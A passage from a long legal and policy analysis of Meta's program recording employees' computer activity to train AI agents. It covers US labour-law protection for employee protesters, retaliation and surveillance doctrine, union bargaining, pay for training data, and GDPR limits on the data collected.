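| Action | Own time, break area | Own time, work area | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a colleague to sign | The Act protects it | The Act protects it | Meta may ban it |
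| Leaving or handing out flyers | The Act protects it | Meta may ban it | Meta may ban it |

Working time is the time when an employee is supposed to be working. It excludes lunch and other breaks, even paid ones, though the boundary is vague for engineers who set their own hours.

A ban must also be neutral. Meta could not introduce one in response to the petition, or enforce one against the petitioners while ignoring flyers for a concert. Employees have no general right to post on walls and noticeboards, but if Meta allows personal notices there, it can't remove only the ones about its tracking software. If Meta took flyers out of the bathrooms, as The Free Press Journal reported, whether that was legal would depend mostly on what else it normally removed.

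Employers have more control over their computer systems. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), the Board held that employers may reserve email and other company systems for work, even in employees' own time. It made exceptions for workplaces where employees have no other reasonable way to reach one another, and for employers that discriminate against protected messages. Meta's staff could talk in the office, use their phones and visit the petition's website, so Meta could probably have limited its internal message board to business matters.

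But Meta had long let employees comment there on executives' announcements, and Bosworth answered some of them himself. Punishing only the critics would have looked like retaliation. A separate website was still safer for the organisers because Meta could not close it or change its rules.

### Disloyalty, leaks and refusing the software

Employees can lose protection because of how they protest. In a 1953 case usually known as *Jefferson Standard*, television technicians in a contract dispute with their station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court let their dismissals stand because it regarded this as disloyalty unrelated to their demands as workers.

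"Employee Data Extraction Factory" is a rude description of Meta, but it is about how the company treats its staff, and the flyers were meant for staff. The petitioners' reference to Meta's fine over stored passwords is more damaging, particularly on a public website, but it is true, and they used it to explain why they didn't trust Meta with their own data. An employee who told advertisers that Meta could not keep data safe, without mentioning the dispute over MCI, would be much more like the Charlotte technicians.

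If the petitioners were wrong about an opt-out for executives, they would usually keep their legal protection unless they knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Leaks carry more risk. Employees may discuss their working conditions with journalists, including the fact that MCI exists and what it records, but they have no general right to pass on confidential files. In 1982, the Board upheld IBM's dismissal of an employee who had circulated confidential pay information. The NLRA also doesn't protect unlawful methods, which may have been a problem for whoever recorded Zuckerberg's meeting in April if they were in California, where recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent.

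Refusing to install MCI, as some employees reportedly did, is also risky. The Act protects people who stop work together, but generally not people who stay at work and choose which instructions to follow. An engineer who joined a walkout over the software would therefore have been legally safer than one who kept working and kept dismissing the notification.

### The Board's new majority

The Board has five seats, and it often reverses its own decisions after the presidency changes hands. In late 2026 it had three Republican members, James Murphy (the chairman), Scott Mayer and James Macy, and one Democrat, David Prouty, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). Another law firm, Jackson Lewis (2026), reports that the fifth seat was vacant.

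By custom, the NLRB needs three votes to overturn a precedent (Teachout, *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*, 2026). The Republicans did not have three votes until Macy took office on 17 August (NLRB, *James R. Macy Sworn in as Board Member*, 2026). Murphy and Mayer had already used footnotes in their decisions to mark precedents they wanted to reconsider.

The new majority overturned a precedent for the first time on 23 September. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that it abandoned tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during otherwise protected activity. The decision rested on procedural findings, and Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* reports that the Board's view of the issue remains uncertain. A Meta employee who swore at an executive in a thread about MCI might therefore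 have less protection than in May. The comments that reporters published were angry but civil, so the employees who wrote them would hardly have needed the leeway.

The main rules for the petition and the flyers still stood. *Washington Aluminum*, *Eastex*, *Republic Aviation* and *Jefferson Standard* are Supreme Court decisions, which the Board cannot overturn. Boards with majorities from both parties have kept *Stoddard-Quirk* in place for more than sixty years. *Caesars Entertainment* favours employers and was decided by a Republican majority, so the present Republican majority has little reason to abandon it.

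The greater danger for employees is that the Board will apply the old rules more narrowly. LeClercq (2025), a law professor, argues in *Labor Strife and Peace* that protection for protest by non-union workers had already weakened, and that current doctrine gives employers several ways to fire workplace agitators. Employers can use some of the limits described above, such as those on disloyalty and working areas, to do this. But a written petition to the employer with hundreds of names is about as clearly protected under Section 7 as a protest without a union can be.

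### Four cases

Suppose an engineer leaves a few flyers in a break room at lunch. The engineer is an employee trying to get colleagues to act together over a condition of their work, and is doing so in a nonworking area on their own time. Meta may not discipline the engineer for leaving the flyers, though it may let its cleaners throw away all stray papers at the end of the day.

If the same engineer leaves the flyers in a meeting room, as protesters did on 12 May, the message is as protected as before, but Meta may ban leaflets there because people work in meeting rooms. If it already had such a rule and applied it to everyone, it could lawfully issue a warning. If it usually ignored leaflets or just asked people to remove them, dismissing the engineer would suggest that it objected to the message. Without a rule, Meta would have little basis for punishing the engineer. Meta would also find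 it harder to treat a room purely as a working area if staff regularly eat lunch or hold social events there.

A manager who signs has much less legal protection. The NLRA defines a supervisor as someone who can use independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or can effectively recommend such decisions. Any one of these powers is enough. An engineering manager who assigns work and effectively decides promotions almost certainly qualifies, and Meta could dismiss them for signing without breaking the NLRA. The engineering manager whose comment under the April announcement drew the most support was probably unprotected too.

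The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* points out that job titles do not decide whether the law covers someone. One signer of the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* is a growth marketing manager, who would be an ordinary employee if the job involves managing campaigns rather than people. Another is an associate general counsel, a senior company lawyer who may fall under a separate exclusion, confirmed by the Supreme Court in 1974, for people who help make and carry out management policy. Although the law generally excludes supervisors, Meta may not dismiss them for refusing to punish employees who signed.

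Many contractors at technology companies are employees of a staffing agency, so they have Section 7 rights. The agency may not fire them for joining Meta employees in protesting software that also records them. If Meta asked the agency to remove a contractor for signing the petition, Meta could also be liable, because the Act's definition of an employee is not limited to one employer's staff. But the worker would have to prove that Meta made the request and why, which could be difficult because a client can end an agency worker's assignment with very little explanation.

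The Act doesn't protect self-employed contractors, who control how they do their work and bear the risk of profit or loss. A worker described as independent in a contract may still be an employee, because the Board looks at the actual working relationship. The petitioners tried to protect contingent workers as a group, but the risks of signing differed considerably among those workers.

### Proving that a layoff was retaliation

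Some of the people Meta laid off on 20 May, less than two weeks after the petition appeared, may have signed it. To win a case, they would have to show that Meta chose them because of the petition. To judge this, the Board uses the test from its 1980 decision in *Wright Line*, which the Supreme Court approved in 1983.

The NLRB's lawyers must show that the employee took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to the activity contributed to the dismissal. If they succeed, the employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

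For a signer, the first step is easy because the name is on a public website. The website also helps to show that Meta knew, but the lawyers would need evidence that the people who chose whom to lay off had seen the name, or strong reasons to infer it. Hostility is harder to prove. Evidence could include something incriminating a manager wrote, or the fact that Meta kept weaker performers on the same team who had not signed. The timing looks suspicious, but Meta had confirmed the size and date of the layoffs two weeks before the petition existed.

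Simply having been a signer who lost a job would prove very little. If Meta had ignored the petition completely and laid off 10 percent of the roughly 1,000 people who had signed by then, about 100 of them would have lost their jobs. With independent choices, the standard deviation, a measure of how far chance usually moves such a number, is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5$$

so chance alone would seldom produce more than about 120. If 200 signers had been laid off, that would be real evidence of a pattern. Even this would need care, because Meta cut some teams more heavily than others and signers were probably concentrated in certain jobs. Nobody has published the actual number.

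Meta's defence would depend on its own records. A dated list from before 7 May with the employee's name on it would almost certainly defeat the employee's case. If the name appeared only after the person had signed, and nobody could explain the change, Meta would struggle to defend itself. The NLRB can subpoena such documents, which is one reason a charge is more useful than a letter of complaint.

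A manager's warning is sometimes easier to prove than a retaliatory layoff. A manager who told an engineer that signing the petition would hurt their career would probably have broken the law just by saying it, as in the Motorola case, and the engineer wouldn't need to show that anything happened afterwards.

### Time limits, remedies and delay

An employee must file a charge with the NLRB, and Meta must receive a copy, within six months of the alleged violation. For a dismissal, the period normally starts when the employee learns of it, even if they stay on the payroll for some weeks afterwards. For someone who received notice on 20 May 2026, the deadline was 20 November.

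A regional office investigates the charge, and the agency's general counsel, whom the president appoints, has final authority over whether to prosecute. Employees cannot take a case to the Board themselves or sue under Section 8(a)(1).

If the employee wins, the Board can order the company to stop the unlawful conduct, offer the job back and pay lost wages. It cannot fine the company or award punitive damages, and it deducts what the employee earned elsewhere. Suppose an engineer on $300,000 a year was out of work for six months, then found a job paying $250,000, and won two years after the layoff. (The salaries are invented.) Ignoring interest, the back pay is

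$$0.5 \times \$300{,}000 + 1.5 \times \$50{,}000 = \$225{,}000$$

That is a lot of money for the engineer, but Meta made about $207,000 in profit a minute in the first quarter of 2026. The order would hardly deter a company that size, although the publicity and the documents disclosed in a hearing might.

Companies usually ask departing employees to release their legal claims in return for severance pay. An employee who signs can still file a charge but may lose the right to back pay. The law also limits confidentiality terms. The NLRB had earlier found that Meta unlawfully restricted what laid-off employees could say about working conditions, according to HRD America's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* (2026). The same article describes the flyers as the sort of activity the Act is meant to protect. That is right about their message but leaves out the rules on working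 areas.

Even a strong case could take years. The Board needs three members to decide cases and lacked them for eleven months in 2025, according to Proskauer (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reports that hundreds of cases were waiting when the Board could decide them again in January 2026. In October the agency closed its Memphis office to save money and divided the work between New Orleans and Little Rock, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

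Cases were slow even before these problems. The Baltimore machinists lost their jobs in January 1959 and won in the Supreme Court in May 1962. The Motorola employees filed their charges in the summer of 1990 and got the appeals court's ruling in May 1993. Many disputes settle much earlier, but a reinstatement order after three years would come far too late for an engineer on a work visa, who may have only about 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country.

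### Charges over the protest

No charge tied to the petition or the flyers has turned up in the NLRB's public dockets. Two other charges against Meta could easily be mistaken for one, but both predate Meta's announcement of MCI. The NLRB's *Meta Platforms* (2026), dated 27 February, concerns the company's site in Bellevue, Washington, and includes allegations of surveillance and of retaliation for concerted activity. The agency approved its withdrawal on 27 April. The NLRB's *Meta* (2025), dated 13 June 2025, concerns workplace rules at the same site. The agency approved its withdrawal on 14 April 2026, a week before the announcement. The dockets still list both cases as open.

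The lack of a charge is weak evidence that Meta did not retaliate against the protesters. Laid-off signers may have preferred severance to a long case, or had no way to find out why Meta chose them. Those who did not file by 20 November can no longer challenge the May layoffs under the NLRA. But each act has its own deadline, so an employee whom Meta punished in July for signing would have until January 2027.

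## Whether US labour law limits the tracking itself

The NLRA would have prohibited Meta from firing an engineer for signing the petition, but that protection did not require Meta to stop recording the engineer. The law protected the Baltimore machinists' walkout over a cold workshop without requiring them to show that the cold was illegal. The recording itself would break the Act only if it interfered with employees' freedom to organise, or if Meta introduced it without first negotiating with a union that represented them.

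### Spying on employees who organise

An employer may watch its staff work, and may observe them organising openly in front of it, but it may not spy on their organising. The NLRB's guide for employers, *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))*, defines spying as "doing something out of the ordinary to observe the activity". A supervisor who crosses the canteen and sees someone handing out leaflets is not spying, but one who has never eaten there and starts sitting by the door to see who takes a leaflet probably is. The rule protects a petition by non-union employees as well as a union campaign.

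Employers also break the law if they create the impression of spying. The test is whether a reasonable employee would conclude from the employer's words or conduct that the employer was watching their protected activity. A manager who tells an organiser "I hear you had a good turnout last night" may break the law even if the manager was guessing.

Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, explains in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022) that an employer also may not introduce monitoring technology in response to protected activity, or use existing technology to discover such activity. One of her examples is AdvancePierre Foods, which went through footage from a break-room security camera to watch employees handing out union literature. The Board ruled in 2018 that this use of the footage was unlawful.

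The Board still enforces these rules. On 2 July, it found that an Amazon security guard on Staten Island had unlawfully watched an employee's union activities and confiscated union literature, and that a second guard had given employees the impression of surveillance (NLRB, 2026).

### Whether MCI was spying

Meta announced MCI on 21 April and the petition appeared about 7 May, so Meta could not have introduced the software in response to the petition. Meta would have to explain any later changes separately. If the organisers had moved their discussions to another app and Meta had added that app to its list a week later, the timing would have strongly suggested that Meta was responding to the organising.

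More importantly, MCI recorded GChat and Gmail, where employees may well have discussed the petition, so Meta probably collected some of their organising. That alone is unlikely to count as spying, because the software recorded everyone in the same way and for an unrelated purpose. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board said that an employer could lawfully monitor its email system if it did "nothing out of the ordinary". It gave as examples of what would be out of the ordinary increasing the monitoring during an organising campaign and aiming it at activists (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *NLRB Holds Employees Have the Right to Use Company Email Systems*). In 2019 the Board abandoned the decision's main holding, that employees had a right to organise over work email, but the passage on monitoring already favoured employers.

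A court ruling about a delivery driver makes an employee's case harder still. Jose Ruiz, a known union supporter in Phoenix, covered the driver-facing camera in his truck while he ate lunch. His manager texted him that this was against the rules. The Board found that the text created an impression of surveillance, since the manager did not usually check the camera without a safety reason and had never texted a driver about it before. In *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. NLRB*, Randolph (2024) rejected that finding for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. He reasoned that a driver who knows the company may watch him at any time, for any purpose, has no particular reason to think it is looking for union activity.

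By that logic, an employer that monitors everybody and warns them broadly is safer than one that monitors occasionally. Meta's employees agree to monitoring when they join, and Meta told them about MCI in a memo. Zuckerberg's assurance that no human was looking at the recordings would also help Meta.

OnLabor's *When Courts Review Agency Decisions, the Legal Standard May Not Matter* fairly objects that the court expected workers to anticipate the use of a power their employer had reserved but never exercised, although the same judge had earlier criticised the Board for relying on unexercised powers when it decided which companies count as a worker's employer. The case also differs from Meta's in an important way: nobody had shown that any union activity ever took place in the cab of a truck with one person in it, whereas colleagues do talk to one another in GChat.

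The NLRB does not consider the ruling binding, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity*. But an employer can appeal any Board order to the court in Washington, wherever the dispute arose, so Meta could have appealed there.

Meta could still have broken the law in how it used the recordings. If someone in human resources had searched them for the petition's web address, the search would have been much like AdvancePierre going through its camera footage. A manager who told an engineer "we can see who's passing that link around" would have created an impression of surveillance, even if the claim was false. In June it emerged that staff across the company could open the data, which would have made such a search easier, but no employee has publicly described a manager running one.

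Someone filed a charge against Meta on 18 May, six days after the flyers. The NLRB docket lists it under "Coercive Actions (Surveillance, etc)" and gives the location as Bellevue, Washington, the same as for the two earlier charges. The docket does not mention MCI or describe the conduct, and the category can include things other than surveillance, so it does not show whether the charge is about the recordings.

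In a July lawsuit, 26 employees alleged that Meta had used AI and keystroke monitoring to pick people on medical or parental leave for the layoffs, according to *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026). HRD America's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that they also allege the monitoring programme captured browser history, messages, email and sometimes voice and video. The allegations concern leave rather than organising. But if the employees prove that Meta used monitoring data to choose whom to lay off, its promise to use the MCI recordings only for training will be much less credible.

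### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

The existing rules are mostly about what an employer is trying to find out. They do little for an employee who says nothing to colleagues because a recorder is running, even if nobody ever looks at the recording. Abruzzo tried to deal with this in her memo of 31 October 2022. Besides restating settled law, she said she would ask the Board to adopt a new test, which works in four steps:

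1. The employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, are presumed unlawful if they would tend to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity.
2. The employer can answer that the practices are narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that nothing less harmful to employees' rights would meet it.
3. If the employer shows this, the Board weighs that need against the employees' rights.
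4. An employer that wins must still tell employees what technology it uses, why, and what it does with the information, unless special circumstances justify secrecy.

MCI would have had trouble with this test. A reasonable employee might well avoid discussing a petition in a chat that the company records. Meta had a business need for training data, but it could have taught a model to use dropdown menus by recording only volunteers or by excluding chat and email. Meta would have done better on disclosure, because it announced the software and its purpose on the first day, though it did not say who could open the recordings.

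The Board never adopted the test. The general counsel, the agency's chief prosecutor, uses memos to tell regional offices what she thinks and which cases she wants to bring. These memos bind neither the Board nor employers, and as Morgan Lewis' *New NLRB Acting General Counsel's Actions and Increased White House Oversight* (2025) explains, each new general counsel can withdraw a predecessor's memos. President Trump appointed William Cowen acting general counsel on 3 February 2025. Eleven days later, Cowen withdrew a long list of memos, including the one on monitoring, according to SHRM's *NLRB General Counsel Memos from Biden Administration Revoked*.

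The memo had been withdrawn more than a year before Meta announced MCI. In May 2026, HRD America told human resources managers that the NLRB considered it illegal to use AI for surveillance that interferes with organising, without mentioning the withdrawal. That statement is still true of spying on organising, because that rule comes from the Board's decisions rather than the memo, but it is misleading about software that records everybody for another purpose.

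Cowen's permanent successor, Crystal Carey, has shown no sign of reviving Abruzzo's approach. In February 2026 she told regional offices to spend less effort on workplace rules that employers had not enforced and that had not demonstrably harmed anyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026). Her memo was about employee handbooks, but the same objection could be made to a complaint that MCI might discourage organising if the complaint cited no one who had been discouraged.

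On 26 August Carey listed seven Board precedents that she had already asked the Board to reconsider and six more that she intended to challenge, most of them favourable to employees, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* (2026). Like Abruzzo's test, her list is not law. She told regional offices to keep prosecuting under existing precedent until the Board overturns it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). But employees can't bring a case to the Board without the general counsel, so a Meta employee who wanted to argue for Abruzzo's test in late 2026 would have needed Carey to make the argument. The Board's Republican majority will last until at least December 2027, according to Jackson Lewis.

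### What a union could have demanded

A company whose employees have a union must negotiate with it over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, and may not change them on its own while talks continue. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board decided that this duty extends to hidden cameras. An employee had found one in an air vent in the men's restroom at one of the company's plants, and the company argued that it did not have to bargain over such cameras. The Board compared the cameras to drug and lie-detector tests, which can also lead to people losing their jobs, and held that installing them was not one of the decisions about the direction of the business that management may make without bargaining.

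Meta could have argued that MCI threatened nobody's job in the way a camera does, because the software was no secret and Meta had promised not to judge anyone's performance by it. A union would have had a good reply, since the software recorded private messages on machines that employees had to use, and Bosworth had said he wanted agents to do most of their work. Abruzzo listed the duty to bargain over tracking technology and the employer's use of the data as settled law. On that view, Meta would have had to negotiate over training AI on records that its security team already kept, as well as over new software.

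A union could have asked Meta to record only employees who consented, track fewer apps, set a date for deleting the data, or pay employees extra. It could also have demanded relevant information. Meta could not lawfully have answered a union's questions about the privacy review as vaguely as Bosworth answered employees in April, although Meta could have withheld legal advice.

Meta would not have had to agree to anything, however. An employer that bargains in good faith and reaches a deadlock may put its final offer into effect, so Meta might have introduced much the same programme some months later. The delay would still have given the union some leverage, because Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals. The union could also have called a strike.

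A union also could not have made Meta negotiate over whether to build AI agents, because that is a decision about what the company makes. If the agents led to layoffs, Meta would have had to bargain at least over the effects, such as severance and retraining. The union could not have represented the engineering managers, who count as supervisors.

Winning such a case does not always help the workers. Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras at its St Louis brewery without consulting the union, and disciplined workers it recorded misbehaving. The Board ruled in 2004 that the company should have bargained first, but the workers who had been dismissed did not get their jobs back. If Meta had skipped bargaining, the Board could have ordered it to stop recording and negotiate, but the Board has no established remedy for a model already trained on the recordings.

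Meta's US office staff had no union, so Meta had no duty to negotiate with them. A staff committee set up by Meta to negotiate over MCI might have counted as a company-controlled union, which the NLRA forbids. To get a union election, employees normally need signed support from 30 percent of the group they want the union to represent. That group could have been much smaller than the whole company, perhaps the engineers in one office, but signatures against MCI would not have counted as support for a union. The rules may also shift in employers' favour, since Benesch (2026) lists bargaining obligations among the rules the new majority could change.

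### Should Meta have paid for the recordings?

In April, Meta's memo told employees that they could help the models just by doing their daily work. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, considers this the most revealing part of the plan. In *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, an essay on the OnLabor blog, he argues that in the same hour the employee now produces both the code or report that the salary pays for and material for building a system that can do the job. The employer gets more from the same hours for the same pay, which he calls "stealth wage theft".

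He concedes that employers have always learned from how their staff work, but he thinks they can now capture more while workers notice less. A worker who trains a successor at least deals with another person. He also cites a survey published by CWA, a US communications union, in which 36 percent of AI data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The survey supports his point about fear more than his point about pay, since data workers are paid specifically to produce training data.

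The argument is strongest as a claim about price. Developers pay for recordings of people using computers, as the OpenCUA team did, so the recordings have a market value. Zuckerberg has said that employees' recordings should be better than contractors'. Meta's employees had also agreed to their salaries before anyone mentioned using recordings of their work to train AI.

Meta could reply that a salary pays for everything an employee produces at work, including by-products. A restaurant that studies its cook's technique to write a training manual does not owe the cook a second wage. MCI also required no extra time or effort from employees. "Wage theft" usually means withholding pay that the law or a contract requires, such as overtime, and an engineer who worked the same hours for the same salary would have no such claim. This reply is very probably right legally, but as a moral argument it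 is less convincing for private messages than for work product.

The sums at stake may be smaller than the phrase "wage theft" suggests. Suppose that an employee completes ten short tasks a day on 230 days a year, and that each recording is worth $1, roughly what Microsoft's researchers paid to generate one with AI agents. The year's recordings are then worth

$$10 \times 230 \times \$1 = \$2{,}300$$

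Even at ten times that price, each employee would receive $23,000 a year, which would do little for people worried about being replaced, since an engineer who was laid off would lose far more. Meta could easily have afforded the lower price. For 10,000 employees, it would owe $23 million a year, less than two hours' profit at the rate it was earning in early 2026.

One engineer could not have bargained for much more pay, because one person's recordings made too little difference to the models, but all the engineers together could have asked for a great deal. This supports De Stefano's conclusion that an individual right to refuse is no substitute for collective bargaining, and that employers should have to negotiate before introducing such systems.

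### Two union agreements on AI training

When the Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood's writers, went on strike in May 2023, its proposals included a ban on using scripts covered by its contract to train AI. After 148 days, it won several limits on how studios use AI. Studios may not require a writer to use AI, must tell writers when material they hand over was generated by AI, and may not treat AI-generated text as source material in a way that reduces a writer's pay or credit. The guild did not win the ban on training, and the 2023 contract only reserves its right to argue that such training is already illegal or breaches the contract. The guild had far more bargaining power than Meta's petitioners, so its failure to win the ban is a discouraging precedent for their main demand.

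The French newspaper Le Monde agreed with its unions to give journalists a quarter of its income from licensing articles to technology companies, including OpenAI. French law helped the journalists by entitling them to a share of what publishers earn when online services reuse their work. American engineers have no such right in the code they write for an employer.

Both agreements cover finished work, such as a script or an article, whereas MCI recorded how people worked. Le Monde's formula also depends on an outside buyer paying a known sum. Meta kept its recordings for its own models, so it had no licensing income to share, and a union there would have had to negotiate a price for each hour of recording instead.

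## What the tool really captured, and what privacy law allows

US labour law protected the people who objected to the recordings but did little to limit the recordings. Privacy law applies to the data, so it can also protect people who never used a recorded laptop. Its power to restrict MCI depended on what the software collected. On 29 May, Reuters reported from internal documents that MCI collected more than Meta had first described.

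### The documents of 29 May

In April, Meta said the tool captured mouse movements, clicks and dropdown menus on "certain applications". It later gave staff a list of more than 200 apps and websites, according to Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling. They also quote a question-and-answer sheet in which Meta wrote that if a US employee was emailing or chatting with someone in another country, "that activity would be captured". So Meta kept the software off laptops in Dublin but collected what people there wrote to colleagues in California. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) points out that the same applied to emails between a US account manager and a European customer.

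One employee analysed MCI's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude and posted the results internally. She found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software. This let MCI collect code changes, the web addresses people visited, the times their computers slept and woke, and whatever they copied and pasted. She wrote that MCI stored this material unencrypted. Copied text is a particular problem because people often copy passwords and account numbers, and a filter that blanks out password fields on the screen won't necessarily catch them on the clipboard.

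Colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same results, so a mistake by Claude is unlikely. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss its specific claims. The post later disappeared, and he would not say whether Meta had removed it. The employee's detailed account of what MCI logged is more convincing than Arnold's general denial. But she also thought the data could produce "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job", which is doubtful because the logs don't include people's goals and reasons.

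Employees also complained that MCI had used up a whole month's home internet quota within days. That is hard to square with occasional snapshots of the screen. Suppose that a quota of 100 gigabytes (100,000 megabytes) lasted five eight-hour days, or 144,000 seconds, and that one compressed screenshot takes up half a megabyte. (The figures are invented.) The software would then have sent

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.5 \times 144{,}000} \approx 1.4$$

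screenshots every second. Clicks and keystrokes take up almost no space by comparison. Either MCI captured the screen far more often than "occasionally", or it wasted a lot of data, for example by sending the same files repeatedly. Arnold declined to say how much it collected.

His main reply was that Meta had installed MCI only on US employees' devices, and that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. Meta gave a similar answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU. According to Paul and Sterling, Meta said that capturing screens and collecting data about EU staff were not the tool's "primary purpose".

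These statements are about what Meta wanted, and MCI could still have collected a great deal of content. Meta had confirmed to its own staff that it did. A model also learns little from a click without a record of the screen it was made on. In April, Zuckerberg had spoken of feeding "content" into the model, Common Dreams reported, though he may have meant data.

### Whether the GDPR covers a message on a US laptop

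The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A chat message from a named employee in Dublin is personal data, whatever the employee's nationality. It is less obvious that EU law binds a company that records the message in California.

One way the GDPR could cover Dublin employees' chats copied by a laptop in California is through Meta's establishment in Ireland. The law applies to anything a company does with personal data "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. Whichever Meta company employs the Dublin staff is responsible for their work data. If that company lets its American parent train AI on their chats, it can't avoid responsibility just because the copy was made in California.

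The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. European regulators generally take monitoring to imply that the company intends to collect and use data about their behaviour. That gives some support to Meta's argument about its "primary purpose", since MCI was tracking the Californian's clicks and the message from Dublin happened to be on the screen. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, told Paul and Sterling that a dispute could depend on whether the collection was "incidental" or counted as monitoring. She thought even limited or indirect capture could break the law.

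The GDPR has no general exception for incidental processing, although The Next Web writes that it has exceptions in some contexts. Once the law applies, it also covers data that a company collects incidentally.

The Dublin employee is therefore probably protected. A customer in Munich who emails someone in California has a weaker case, unless the email concerns the business of one of Meta's EU offices. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, so Meta's London staff are in much the same position as those in Dublin.

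### Legal basis

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Three of them (a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests and a public task) clearly don't fit MCI. A fourth, necessity for a contract, covers running the chat system, which employees need to do their jobs, but it doesn't cover training AI on what they write there, because their jobs don't require that.

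Meta can't rely on consent either. Arnold said Meta had notified non-US employees "in the interest of transparency", but notifying employees is not the same as asking for their consent. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely agree to something their employer wants. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) raises the same doubt about Meta's American staff, whose employer was about to lay off a tenth of them.

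That leaves "legitimate interests", the basis Meta already claims for training AI on its European users' data, according to Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council. This basis applies only if the company is pursuing a lawful interest, the data is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people whose data is used don't outweigh it.

Building AI agents is probably a lawful interest. Meta has more difficulty showing that the collection was necessary, and its own defence makes this harder. Either Arnold was wrong to describe MCI as being about how people use computers and not about content, or Meta had no need for the words of a message from Dublin. If it didn't need them, it could have left chat and email off the list of apps, or blanked out the text before storing it.

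Meta also took more from these employees than it had proposed to take from its users. Its 2024 plan for Europe covered public posts by adults, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. In April 2025, Meta said it would not train on private messages, Fortune (2025) reported. European users could also opt out. The Dublin employee's messages were private, and the employee could avoid the software only by not writing to American colleagues who had it.

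### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Sardeli sees a clear problem here because Meta held the chats to let people communicate at work and to fulfil their employment contracts, and in her view putting them into an AI model is incompatible with those purposes.

The GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility: how closely the two purposes are linked, the relationship between the person and the company, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Meta has an argument on the last two, because it promised not to use the recordings to assess anyone and to mask screen content during training. The other three favour the employee, who was writing privately to a colleague, has far less power than the employer, and may have written about something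 sensitive.

Meta could argue that it did not reuse any data, because MCI made a new recording intended for AI training from the start. That would avoid the compatibility test, but Meta would then need a separate legal basis for the recording and would again have to show that the recording was necessary.

Sardeli is probably right, though it is not settled how strictly regulators will apply the rule to AI training. The DPC has an open inquiry into whether X, the social network, complied with purpose limitation when it used public posts to train its Grok model, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Using private chats between colleagues would be harder for Meta to justify than using public posts.

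### Health and other sensitive data

A legitimate interest is never enough to justify using some kinds of data, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A company may use such data only under a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law, and none of these obviously applies to training a computer-use agent. Meta's British staff were joining a union that spring, so a message to an American colleague about the union campaign could have been sensitive data.

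The law also makes it hard to excuse sensitive data as a small part of a large collection. In a 2023 dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole set of data if the set includes sensitive data that the company cannot separate from the rest when collecting it, unless an exception applies. A screenshot of an inbox is a good example of such a set. Meta would have had to filter out sensitive messages before collecting them, because masking them during training would have been too late.

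### A chat about sick leave

Meta told staff that MCI's data was "dissociated" from information identifying the employee, and that it therefore could not look up or delete any one person's data. The dissociation is plausible, because training a model on clicks doesn't require knowing whose they are. Removing employee numbers would also have made the recordings harder to use in performance reviews. But it would not have removed any identifying details in the recordings themselves.

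Suppose an employee in Dublin writes to a colleague in Menlo Park: "I'm having my knee operation on Tuesday, so Priya is running the Lisbon launch until I'm back on the 30th." MCI records the colleague's screen, and Meta's software then deletes the sender's name and photograph but keeps the text.

Anyone on the team would know at once who wrote it. A stranger with access to a staff directory could work it out too. Say that 2,000 people work in the Dublin office, that one in 40 of them is on the team handling the launch, and that one in 50 is away on medical leave that week. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that illness is spread evenly across teams.) The expected number of people who fit is

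$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{40} \times \frac{1}{50} = 1$$

The software also left Priya's name in the message. If Meta still had the original chat, it could search its chat system for the same sentence instead of working from clues.

Under European law this is pseudonymous data, which counts as personal as long as the company has a realistic way to identify the person. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data without names can be anonymous for an outside recipient who has no realistic way to do so. That ruling would not help Meta, which could identify the person from its chat system, staff directory and leave records. The text is also health data. In a 2003 case about a Swedish parish worker's web page, the court held that a mention of a colleague's injured foot and part-time medical leave was health data.

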